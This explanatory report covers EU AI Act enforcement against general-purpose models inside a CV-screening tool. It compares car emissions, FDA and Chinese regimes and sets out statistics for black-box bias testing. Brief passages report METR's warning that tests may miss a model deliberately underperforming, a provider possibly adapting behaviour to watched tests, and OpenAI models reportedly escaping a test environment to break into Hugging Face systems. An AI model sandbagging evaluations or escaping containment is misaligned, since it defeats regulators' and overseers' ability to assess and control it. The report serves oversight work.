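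In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed both provisions on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He argued that API testing alone cannot reveal some systemic risks. He cited METR, an independent testing organisation, which warned in its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 that its methods might not catch a model deliberately underperforming. He also argued that a provider might adapt its model's behaviour to the Commission's tests if it could watch them.

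Uuk also asked for enough time for each evaluation, in proportion to the model's complexity. The final regulation sets no minimum time and leaves the conditions of access to be set in each decision. Uuk also wanted access to versions of the model with and without its safety measures. The final text doesn't mention this, although employee-level access may well include it.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, either from its scientific panel or through an open call. It must take into account any contract an expert has had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must also declare their interests, a duty that Uuk had found missing from the draft.

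With this kind of access, evaluators could run the applicant's CV on the version of the model the firm used, if the US company still has it. They could remove any instructions that the US company adds on its own servers and see whether the score changes. They could also look in the model's activations for signs of how it treats a gap in employment, although current methods may not give a clear answer.

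However, the Commission probably couldn't use Article 92 for such a case. Unfair scoring of job applicants isn't obviously a systemic risk of the most capable models. Checking the US company's compliance is also a poor reason to use it, because Article 53 mainly requires model providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and cooperate with authorities. It doesn't require a model to treat job applicants equally.

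The Commission could use an evaluation to check whether the documentation is accurate. If the US company had reported that career breaks made no difference to the model's ratings, but the inspector's tests suggested otherwise, the Commission would have a reason to investigate. Without such a discrepancy, it would have little to evaluate. The Act thus gives the Commission its deepest access mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks, and an inspector with an ordinary product complaint may struggle to benefit from it.

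The case would be stronger if the same model caused the same problem in many products. Under Article 74(11), in the European Commission's text, national authorities can propose a joint investigation with the Commission into a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in two or more member states. A career-break penalty that came from a popular model would probably appear in several firms' recruitment tools. In a joint investigation, the inspectors of those tools would work with the Commission, which supervises the model.

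The CV firm can also complain to the European Commission. Since 31 July 2026, the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has taken complaints from product providers who believe that a model provider has broken its obligations. If the US company never supplied the information that Article 53 requires, a complaint would put that on record and support the inspector's own request. Many firms will hesitate to complain. Uuk warned that a company that complains about its supplier risks worse access, higher prices or losing the service, and he asked for a rule keeping the complainant's identity confidential by default.

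### When the AI Office supervises the product as well

If the US company and the CV firm were the same company or part of the same group, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. Recital 31 of the amending law, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives coherence as the reason, since the Commission already supervises the models.

The AI Office also has exclusive competence over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who made the model. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain police, border and financial systems. They also supervise employers that use the US company's CV tool, unless the employer belongs to the same group as that company.

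| Product | Who supervises its provider | How the supervisor can reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| The European firm's CV tool, using the US company's model | National authority | Requests to the AI Office or the Commission |
| A CV tool that the US company sells itself | AI Office | Its own powers over the tool and the model |
| The European firm's CV tool, built into a very large online platform | AI Office | Its own powers over the tool and the model |
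| A surgical robot whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside it | National authority for medical devices | Demands to the maker, which holds the model |

For the products it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority and some additional ones. *Article 75a*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the new provision, includes the power to order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain those systems, and retain data and documents. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors, and can recover the full costs of its work on a case from a company that has broken the rules. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, but not elsewhere, to carry out inspections, during which they can copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

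Under Article 75a, the AI Office can request information from a company by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company need not answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. With a formal decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine, and the company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

As a result, two identical CV tools could face quite different investigations. If the US company sold one, the AI Office could order access to the tool, demand its training data sets and request the model's documentation, all without asking another authority. If the European firm sold the other, a national inspector could make similar demands about the tool but would depend on the AI Office for anything about the model. A rejected applicant cannot know which kind of tool produced the score, and has the same interest in a thorough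 investigation either way.

A national authority can't investigate the provider of a product that the AI Office supervises, but if it suspects a problem, it can ask the AI Office to investigate under Article 75(2a). The authority must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules that the company may have broken and give well-founded reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it intends to act and, if not, why. The Act sets no time limit for the investigation itself. The AI Office must keep the authority informed of major developments, without disclosing confidential information.

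The request must go through the country's single point of contact, which many member states were late to name. Applicants can more directly use a complaint tool the Commission has opened that lets anyone report suspected breaches by products under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

A further rule, Article 75(2), covers general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, that an employer could use directly for a high-risk purpose. For example, a recruiter might paste CVs into a chatbot and ask for a ranking. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must cooperate with the AI Office on a compliance evaluation. This could give a national inspector more than Article 75(3) does, because the AI Office would help evaluate the product rather than just pass on documents.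 But if the chatbot's provider also made the model, as is often the case, the AI Office is exclusively competent and the authority can only assist or make a request under Article 75(2a).

### Can a national authority demand answers from the model provider directly?

Some of the Act's wording suggests that the inspector could send the US company a binding demand without going through the AI Office. The powers in the 2019 market surveillance law apply to an "economic operator", and Article 74(1)(a) of the AI Act extends that term to all operators identified in Article 2(1).

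The term "operator" includes providers, and the US company is the provider of its model. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes "operator" as an overarching category that allows common rules for everyone in the chain. Article 2(1) covers providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Together, these provisions make the US company an economic operator. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou also read the clause as covering every entity within Article 2(1).

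Market surveillance powers concern products, and Article 74(1)(b) extends the word "product" only to AI systems. A model on its own isn't an AI system. This limits what the inspector can ask the company that made the model, but doesn't rule out every request. The model is part of the CV tool, so information about how it rates CVs is arguably information about a technical aspect of the tool.

The Commission's exclusive power under Article 88 covers the rules for model providers in Chapter V of the Act. An inspector who asks the US company about the CV tool's accuracy is enforcing the high-risk requirements, which are in another chapter, against the CV firm. Article 88 is therefore a weaker objection to this request than it first appears.

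Article 75(3) is the hardest obstacle to demanding information directly from the model provider. It creates a special procedure for getting information about a model, with conditions to meet and an AI Office that selects what to hand over. Legislators would have had little reason to write it if any national authority could demand the same information from the provider. A specific rule in the AI Act also takes priority over the general product law, and Article 75(3) is such a rule. It could be read as applying where a direct demand has failed, perhaps because the company is abroad and ignores it, but an authority that fined the US company for ignoring a direct demand would run a serious risk of losing in court.

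The inspector should still write to the US company. Article 53(3) obliges model providers to cooperate "as necessary" with national authorities as well as with the Commission. The national authority can't enforce that duty, but the Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that the Commission could fine a company for breaching it. Unless its model is open-source, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, whom the inspector can contact. If the company refuses or doesn't reply, the inspector has better evidence of having made all appropriate efforts.

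A firm may get its model through a reseller outside the EU, from a developer that never offered it in Europe. The Future of Life Institute argues that the Act probably still covers the developer once a product containing the model goes on sale in the EU, but notes that this has yet to be confirmed in practice. Until then, the developer could claim that it has no duty to answer anyone in Europe.

### The first months of enforcement

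The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their obligations. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the requests from the recipients' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office expected companies to have worked out whether the rules applied to them, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

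Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reported that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and linked the requests to a series of security incidents that summer. In one of them, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

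These subjects all concern the model providers' own obligations. None of the accounts mentions a question about a particular product or a request that began with a national authority.

According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Article 75a allows a company to leave a simple request unanswered, but it applies to AI systems. Article 91 applies to models and requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, so a model provider that left the documents unanswered because of their title would be taking a risk.

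The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogues with model providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This approach may work well for improving a company's overall safety practices over several meetings, but it suits a national inspector less well, because the inspector has one product, one complaint and perhaps a single question about the model.

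The AI Office's capacity may be the tightest limit on what an authority can obtain. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in late July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The office also has other units, and it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But it has to supervise dozens of model providers, investigate AI products from model companies and very large platforms, and answer requests from authorities in 27 countries. Recital 29 of the amending law calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Recitals aren't binding, though, and this one doesn't change the EU's budget procedure.

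By early December 2026, no authority had publicly reported using Article 75(3). This is weak evidence about whether the procedure works, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. An authority investigating an AI product today, for instance over a prohibited practice, would have to rely on Article 88(2) and the model provider's duty to cooperate. The 30-day deadline probably won't be tested until 2028, when authorities have had time to open investigations and find that they can't finish them without information about the model.

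## How do other product regimes inspect parts they cannot open?

Regulators dealt with sealed parts from outside suppliers long before language models existed. They have tested finished products in ordinary use, let suppliers file confidential information with the regulator, and required sellers to list their components. China has gone further with AI and checks a model once, before other companies build services on it. Each of these four methods would give the inspector of the CV tool some information about the model inside, but none would fully explain a low score.

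### Road tests and the Volkswagen engine software

A modern diesel car has an engine control unit, a small computer that controls, among other things, how much fuel is injected and how intensively the exhaust is cleaned. Volkswagen bought its units from Bosch. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *How They Did It* that Bosch built the unit and wrote its software, and the carmaker then set numerical values in it for each model of car. They found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. The CV firm is in a similar position when it adds a system prompt to a model it didn't make.

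Regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published speed profile. A fixed profile makes the test fair and repeatable, but the manufacturer also knows exactly what the test looks like.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five Californian routes, covering motorways, cities and hills. Two of the cars also took the official test at a California Air Resources Board (CARB) laboratory. The results for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases, were as follows.

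| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly rural route | Not tested |

The researchers could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engines were already warm, so cold starts, which usually raise emissions, weren't the cause. Car A did emit more NOx while it was cleaning its soot filter, but the increase was at most about 90%, far too little to explain a factor of 15. A diesel could also meet the limit on most of the same roads, as Car C did.

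The tests could not show why cars A and B behaved this way. The report didn't name the cars and limited its conclusions to the three vehicles tested. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated further and demanded an explanation. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, Volkswagen admitted to using a "defeat device", according to CARB's letter to the company (2015). This software recognised official tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes the device as a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification. The allegations covered roughly 482,000 cars in the United States, which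 emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

So the agencies obtained an admission before any outsider had published the code. They had measurements the company couldn't explain away, and they could withhold the EPA certificate that every car sold in the United States needs, because a car with a defeat device doesn't qualify for one. An EU authority can demand an explanation from the CV firm in the same way, but for most AI software it has no certificate to withhold, so it would have to rely on orders and fines.

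### What only the engine code could show

Outsiders eventually read the software. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), Felix Domke described buying a very similar Bosch control unit on eBay for about €150 and extracting its code. He found the instructions that reduced the dose of AdBlue, a fluid that removes NOx from the exhaust, as soon as the car stopped following the European test cycle.

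Domke then joined Contag and colleagues, who worked out how Volkswagen's device recognised a test. The Bosch documentation calls the function an "acoustic condition". It works in three steps:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks that the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure are within set limits. If they are, it assumes that a test may be under way and runs the engine cleanly.
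2. As the car moves, the software compares the distance covered with the time elapsed. It holds up to ten pairs of curves, several of which closely follow the profile of an official test.
3. Once the car has strayed outside every pair of curves, the software concludes that this can't be a test and switches to the dirtier settings.

Some versions from December 2014 also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees. CARB was already investigating Volkswagen by then.

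The team also wrote a program to search for such curves. It successfully analysed 924 versions of the software, mostly from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, and flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of them. In 333 of those, at least one test profile was active. A typical analysis took less than two minutes, at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers. But because the program looked only for curves, it would have missed the timer-based device that the team found by hand in the Fiat 500X.

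Unlike the road tests, the code showed how the device worked, which other models probably had it and which company had written it. Contag and colleagues found "strong evidence" that Bosch created the devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled them. Bosch declined to comment on the study, BloombergNEF reported. It had earlier rejected car owners' claims that its employees had conspired with Volkswagen, calling them "wild and unfounded".

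### How much of the Volkswagen method carries over

The inspector of the CV tool can copy the road test by submitting realistic CVs through an ordinary account and comparing the scores with the results in the firm's test reports. If the reports show no penalty for career breaks but the tool applies one, the firm has a discrepancy to explain, even if nobody knows the cause.

The comparison will rarely be as clear as it was for the cars. The law set a numerical limit for NOx, and car A exceeded it by a factor of at least 15. The AI Act sets no maximum difference between the scores of two otherwise identical applicants, so the inspector would first have to argue how large a gap is too large.

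The code analysis is much harder to repeat on an AI model. Every Volkswagen contained a complete copy of Bosch's software, and the carmaker distributed new versions to garages, but an inspector cannot buy a second-hand copy of the US company's model for €150. Even if the inspector obtained the weights, they would contain no readable rule, such as "switch when the steering wheel turns", that a search program like the one Contag and colleagues wrote could look for. A preference for unbroken employment would be spread across a very large number of values.

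The CV inspector is better off in one respect, because the CV firm's contribution includes a system prompt in plain language. An inspector can read the prompt without the US company's help, although its effect still depends on the model. Volkswagen's own contribution was a set of numbers that meant little without Bosch's documentation, which the researchers had to get from car-tuning websites.

### Secrets filed with the regulator

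Makers of medicines and medical devices often depend on a supplier that won't tell them how its product is made. A drug company may buy gel capsules, for example, from a manufacturer that keeps the ingredients secret, but the regulator still needs to know what patients will swallow. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, used this example to explain the master file, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long accepted for both drugs and devices.

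The supplier sends a file of confidential information straight to the FDA, then authorises particular customers to refer to it in their own applications. The reviewer reads the file and the application together, but the customer never sees the file. The FDA created the system for devices to protect suppliers' trade secrets while allowing a sound scientific evaluation. One file can also serve several applications, which saves the supplier from answering the same questions repeatedly.

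The FDA has been moving this idea towards software. In January 2025, it published a notice on master files for computer models and simulations that generic drug companies use to support their applications. The law firm Covington pointed out in *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) that the notice did not mention artificial intelligence. The consultancy Innolitics, which prepares FDA submissions, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that it asked FDA staff in 2024 about a device with another company's model inside, and they suggested a master file.

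On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and it included a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A foundation model is much the same thing as a general-purpose AI model. Filing would be voluntary. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a file could cover:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
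- supported uses, known limitations and ways in which the model fails
- results on health care tests, including results for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

For the CV tool, an inspector could use a file with equivalent contents to answer many of the questions that the firm can't. If the US company had tested its model on CVs with career breaks, the file would include the results, and the inspector wouldn't need to guess which document to request.

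A master file would not count as approval of the model. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, including how it configures the model and the setting in which people will use the product. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also stresses that the maker must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model. The AI Act likewise holds the seller responsible.

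### Would model companies file?

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and it doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, noting that the FDA published a discussion paper on an earlier generation of AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only several years later.

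Regulators also have little practical experience to draw on. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none based on generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. That product puts a conversational language model on top of a fixed medical protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative AI device.

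The larger doubt is whether model companies would take part. A capsule maker files because drug companies can't sell its capsules otherwise, but medical devices are probably a tiny part of a large AI company's business. In its paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks some developers might file to attract device makers as customers. That seems plausible for a company that specialises in health care, but less so for one with hundreds of millions of users.

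A file can also contain only what the developer knows. The FDA noted in a 2024 summary for its advisory committee that developers typically cannot know everything in the data they use, because the data sets are so large. A capsule maker can list every ingredient, but the US company probably couldn't say how many pages of career advice in its training text disparage gaps in employment, even if it could describe where the text came from.

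In the EU, model providers already have to prepare much of this paperwork, but with a master file, the regulator would have it before a case began. The FDA reads master files when it reviews an application, but most high-risk software in the EU does not go through such a review. Inspectors investigating a product already in use would therefore need access to a European version, and someone would have to decide whether a national authority could read the whole file or only extracts selected by the AI Office.

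### Lists of components

A cheaper method is to require manufacturers to list what is inside their products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, requires them to draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's software components. The list must cover at least the components that the product uses directly. Most of the law applies from December 2027.

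Manufacturers don't have to publish the list, but a market surveillance authority can obtain it with a reasoned request if it needs it to check compliance. Authorities can also collect lists for a whole category of products to find out how far the EU depends on particular components. This second use may be more valuable, because when someone discovers a security flaw in widely used code, an authority with the lists can find the affected products without testing each of them.

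Such a list could do the same for AI products. If one inspector found a career-break penalty that seemed to come from the US company's model, a search would show which other recruitment tools used it, and the inspectors of those tools could compare results. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common standards for software component lists, already have fields for AI models and data sets, and CycloneDX can also record outside services that a product calls.

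However, the legal duty fits the CV tool badly. The Cyber Resilience Act covers processing on remote servers only if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed under its responsibility. The US company's general-purpose model, built for thousands of customers, probably fails this test. If the CV tool is only a website, with nothing for the employer to install, the law may not cover the tool either. An inspector would then have to rely on the AI Act's technical documentation, which need not be in a format a computer can search.

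Inspectors can also learn less from a component list about a model's behaviour than about a software flaw. A security flaw in version 2.1 of a software library is present in every copy, though some products may never run the faulty part. A model's preference, however, may appear with one system prompt and disappear with another. Two firms could list the same model and version, and only one of their tools might penalise a career break. Inspectors could use the list to decide where to look, but they would still have to test each product.

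### China's filing and registration rule

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim measures for generative AI services in 2023. They require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. If another company's app simply calls a model that has already been through this procedure, the app needs only a lighter registration with the regulator's local branch. In a January 2025 notice, the regulator described this division and told companies to display the name of the model and its filing or registration number in the app or on its product page.

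Under this arrangement, the app states which model it uses and the regulator already holds a file on that model. Inspectors in the EU spend much time on these two matters. The local office can concentrate on what the app adds. Small companies also have less work, since they needn't document a model they can't examine.

The procedure would help less with the CV tool than this suggests. The authorities mainly look for politically or socially harmful answers rather than unfair scores, so a model could pass their review and still mark down candidates with career breaks. The 2023 measures also apply to services for the public, so a tool that only employers use may fall outside them. The lighter route is for apps that call a filed model directly. A firm that fine-tuned the model on old CVs would have changed what the regulator reviewed, and would probably need its own filing.

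When regulators rely on one review of the model, any fault the reviewers miss remains in every registered app built on it, and each local office may assume that somebody else has checked. China's rule also gives the state advance control over which models the public can use. The useful part for Europe is the public reference number that connects a product to the model inside it, which would not require prior approval of either.

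### When the part can change overnight

Volkswagen's engine software changed over the years, but each file from the repair portal carried a part number and a revision, so Contag and colleagues could follow the defeat device through eight years of updates. Capsules already in a pharmacy are a fixed stock because their maker can't alter them. An inspector of a hosted model may have neither a numbered version nor a fixed stock to examine.

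The FDA's paper treats this as a problem of change control, the procedure by which a manufacturer assesses a modification before releasing it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the range of options. The manufacturer might only have to document its assessment internally for some changes, but might need the FDA's authorisation before releasing others. The predetermined change control plan falls between these options. The manufacturer describes expected changes in advance and the FDA approves the plan, so those changes don't each need a new application.

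Such a plan works best when the manufacturer decides what changes and when. A device maker can't describe an update that its supplier hasn't announced. The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) adds that the FDA's quality rules require new verification after a design change, while a generative AI product may drift without a distinct change to trigger that verification. She thinks some of the proposed post-sale monitoring may need new legal powers.

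A language model can also give different answers to the same question. The road tests varied too. On a long drive between California and Washington State, car B's NOx emissions swung widely between stretches of road, but they averaged six times the limit, so the variation hardly mattered. By contrast, if the CV tool scores the same CV 71 and then 74, a single pair of tests cannot reveal a three-point penalty for a career break. The inspector needs many pairs and a statistical argument. The FDA's paper similarly proposes testing medical products as examiners test doctors, on a broad sample of tasks, with repeated runs and reworded questions among the checks.

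The missing sample causes most trouble when the company disputes the result. Volkswagen could have asked for the same car to be tested again on the same rollers. The CV firm might respond to the inspector's findings by saying that the tool no longer behaves that way, which may be true if the US company has updated the model since the inspection. If nobody can run the old version again, the case depends on the inspector's record of the exact CVs, the scores, the dates and whatever the tool revealed about the model that produced them.

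## What can be learned by testing the product from outside?

To test the CV tool from outside, an inspector needs only an account and a supply of CVs. The inspector submits the CVs, records the scores and counts how often the tool does something it shouldn't. This kind of black-box inspection has six steps:

1. Turn the legal requirement into a failure that two people would count in the same way.
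2. Obtain the product as a customer would, if necessary under a cover identity.
3. Write test cases that resemble real use, and decide in advance what a correct result would be.
4. Run each case several times, because the same input can produce different outputs.
5. Grade the outputs by a written rule.
6. Keep the inputs, outputs and settings, so that someone else can check the result.

### What counts as a failure?

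Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices behind that phrase: which errors to measure, how to balance several measures, which test data to use and where to set the pass mark. Their example is a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma".

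Recruitment has the same problem. If employers shortlist one applicant in 20, a tool that rejects everyone will agree with them 95% of the time. The inspector should therefore keep separate counts of strong applicants the tool rejects and weak ones it recommends.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the EU's technical standards to focus on procedure and leave companies, and ultimately enforcement agencies, to set the pass mark. An inspector can most easily defend a pass mark taken from the accuracy figures in the firm's own technical file, because the firm would struggle to call its own standard unreasonable. For example, if the firm states there that equally qualified men and women score within two points of each other, the inspector can test that claim.

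How an authority defines failure can change the result a great deal. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked six AI models questions about US elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were wrong or outdated. The figure rises to 29% if it also includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Either definition is reasonable, but an authority should choose one before it sees any outputs, or the company will accuse it of picking the worse number.

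### Writing and running the tests

Writing good test cases requires knowledge of the subject. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials about what voters ask, and compiled full answers from official sources before grading anything. For the CV tool, the inspector could take real job advertisements, write CVs of varying quality and ask experienced recruiters which applicants they would interview.

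Test cases meant to differ in one respect often differ in others. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined a set of tweets in African American English that researchers had used to test models for dialect bias. Each tweet came with a "translation" into standard American English. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation, so a model that reacted badly to the original might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

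Career breaks are similarly difficult to test. If the inspector deletes three years of work from a CV, the applicant also loses three years of experience, and the firm will say that the tool gave her a lower score for that reason. The inspector can give both applicants the same number of years in work by having the one with the break start her career earlier, but then that applicant looks older. Names are easier to test because an employer has no legitimate reason to care about them.

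The inspector must also stop one test from influencing the next. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran every question five times, each time in a new chat and a fresh browser profile. They also turned off personalisation and rotated between accounts. The CV tool may score applicants relative to others in the same batch, so the inspector should also vary the batches and keep the two versions of a CV apart.

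For each run, the inspector should save the file submitted, the tool's full response, the time, the account, the settings and any sign of which model produced the answer. The inspector should keep successful runs as well as failures, because calculating a failure rate requires both. A cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, lets the authority show later that the evidence is intact.

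### How many trials are enough?

If the tool fails each trial with probability *p* and the trials are independent, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 299 trials is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, and it is smaller for any higher rate. An inspector who runs 299 trials without a failure can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. For any other rate *p*, the number of trials *n* must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

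| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If *n* trials produce no failures, the inspector can rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. If there is one failure, the inspector needs 473 trials in total, rather than 299, to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

The larger numbers of trials take time to run. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the chatbots' bot detection. At that rate, 2,995 trials would take about 60 hours.

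The calculation also shows that finding no errors means little without the number of trials. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that the error rates of Google's AI and ChatGPT on voting questions fell from 6.9% and 8.2% in one round of tests to 0% in the next. Zero errors in 100 answers, for example, would still be compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%.

Independence is the condition testers most easily break. An inspector who submits one CV 299 times learns very little about how the tool treats other CVs. The trials should be a random sample of the kind of use the conclusion covers, such as applications for office jobs in one country.

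Market surveillance authorities don't certify products, so they will more often use the same formula to work out how many trials they need to find a fault. If a fault occurs in 1% of cases, 299 trials give the inspector a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Matched CVs

A single failure can't prove unequal treatment, because the inspector has to compare how often the tool shortlists two groups. Suppose it shortlists 30% of applicants with one kind of name and 25% of equally qualified applicants with another. The inspector sends different CVs for each group and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (statisticians call this 80% power), with a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The number of CVs needed in each group is roughly:

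*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in the second bracket measures how much the yes-or-no results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting small gaps requires large samples. Detecting a difference between 30% and 27.5% would take about 5,100 CVs per group.

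Most of the variation in a CV-screening tool's decisions arises because some applicants are much stronger than others. The inspector can remove this effect by submitting each CV twice, changing only the name. A strong applicant gets through under both names and a weak one under neither, so the inspector can tell which name the tool favours only from the pairs with different outcomes.

Suppose 7.5% of the CVs succeed only under the first name and 2.5% only under the second. The gap is still five points, but the inspector needs only about 310 pairs, or 620 submissions instead of 2,500. The reduction depends on how often the two versions get the same result. If the tool's decisions were so random that the two results were unrelated, they would differ in 40% of pairs, and the inspector would again need about 1,250 pairs, or 2,500 submissions. The inspector can measure this randomness by submitting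 some CVs twice under the same name.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real US job advertisements and created 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

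McNemar's test shows whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. The test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that favour each side. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the figures for GPT-3.5-turbo give about 186.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to three percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that they know which group a tool disadvantages, or that last year's result applies to this year's model. Gao and colleagues used their own short prompt to test the models, so their figures don't describe any recruitment product on sale.

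They also dealt with two statistical problems that an inspector will meet. They used each job advertisement for four pairs, and pairs that share an advertisement aren't fully independent, so they recalculated the uncertainty by advertisement. They also made 14 comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. When they applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant.

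Testers also need to choose names carefully, because a single name may suggest an age or a social class as well as an ethnic group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, from lists that other researchers had validated with US records. A European authority would need equivalent lists for its own country.

A CV without a name is a useful control. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with either a male or a female name than with no name. Comparing only male and female names could have missed this effect. The control can also test the CV firm's filters, which may remove names before the text reaches the model. If the filters work, the named and nameless versions should get the same scores, apart from random variation.

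Inspectors can detect a bias more easily if they use mainly borderline CVs, because those are the ones whose outcome a name can change. But this exaggerates the bias's effect on ordinary applicants, so the authority should say how it chose the CVs.

### Grading answers by machine

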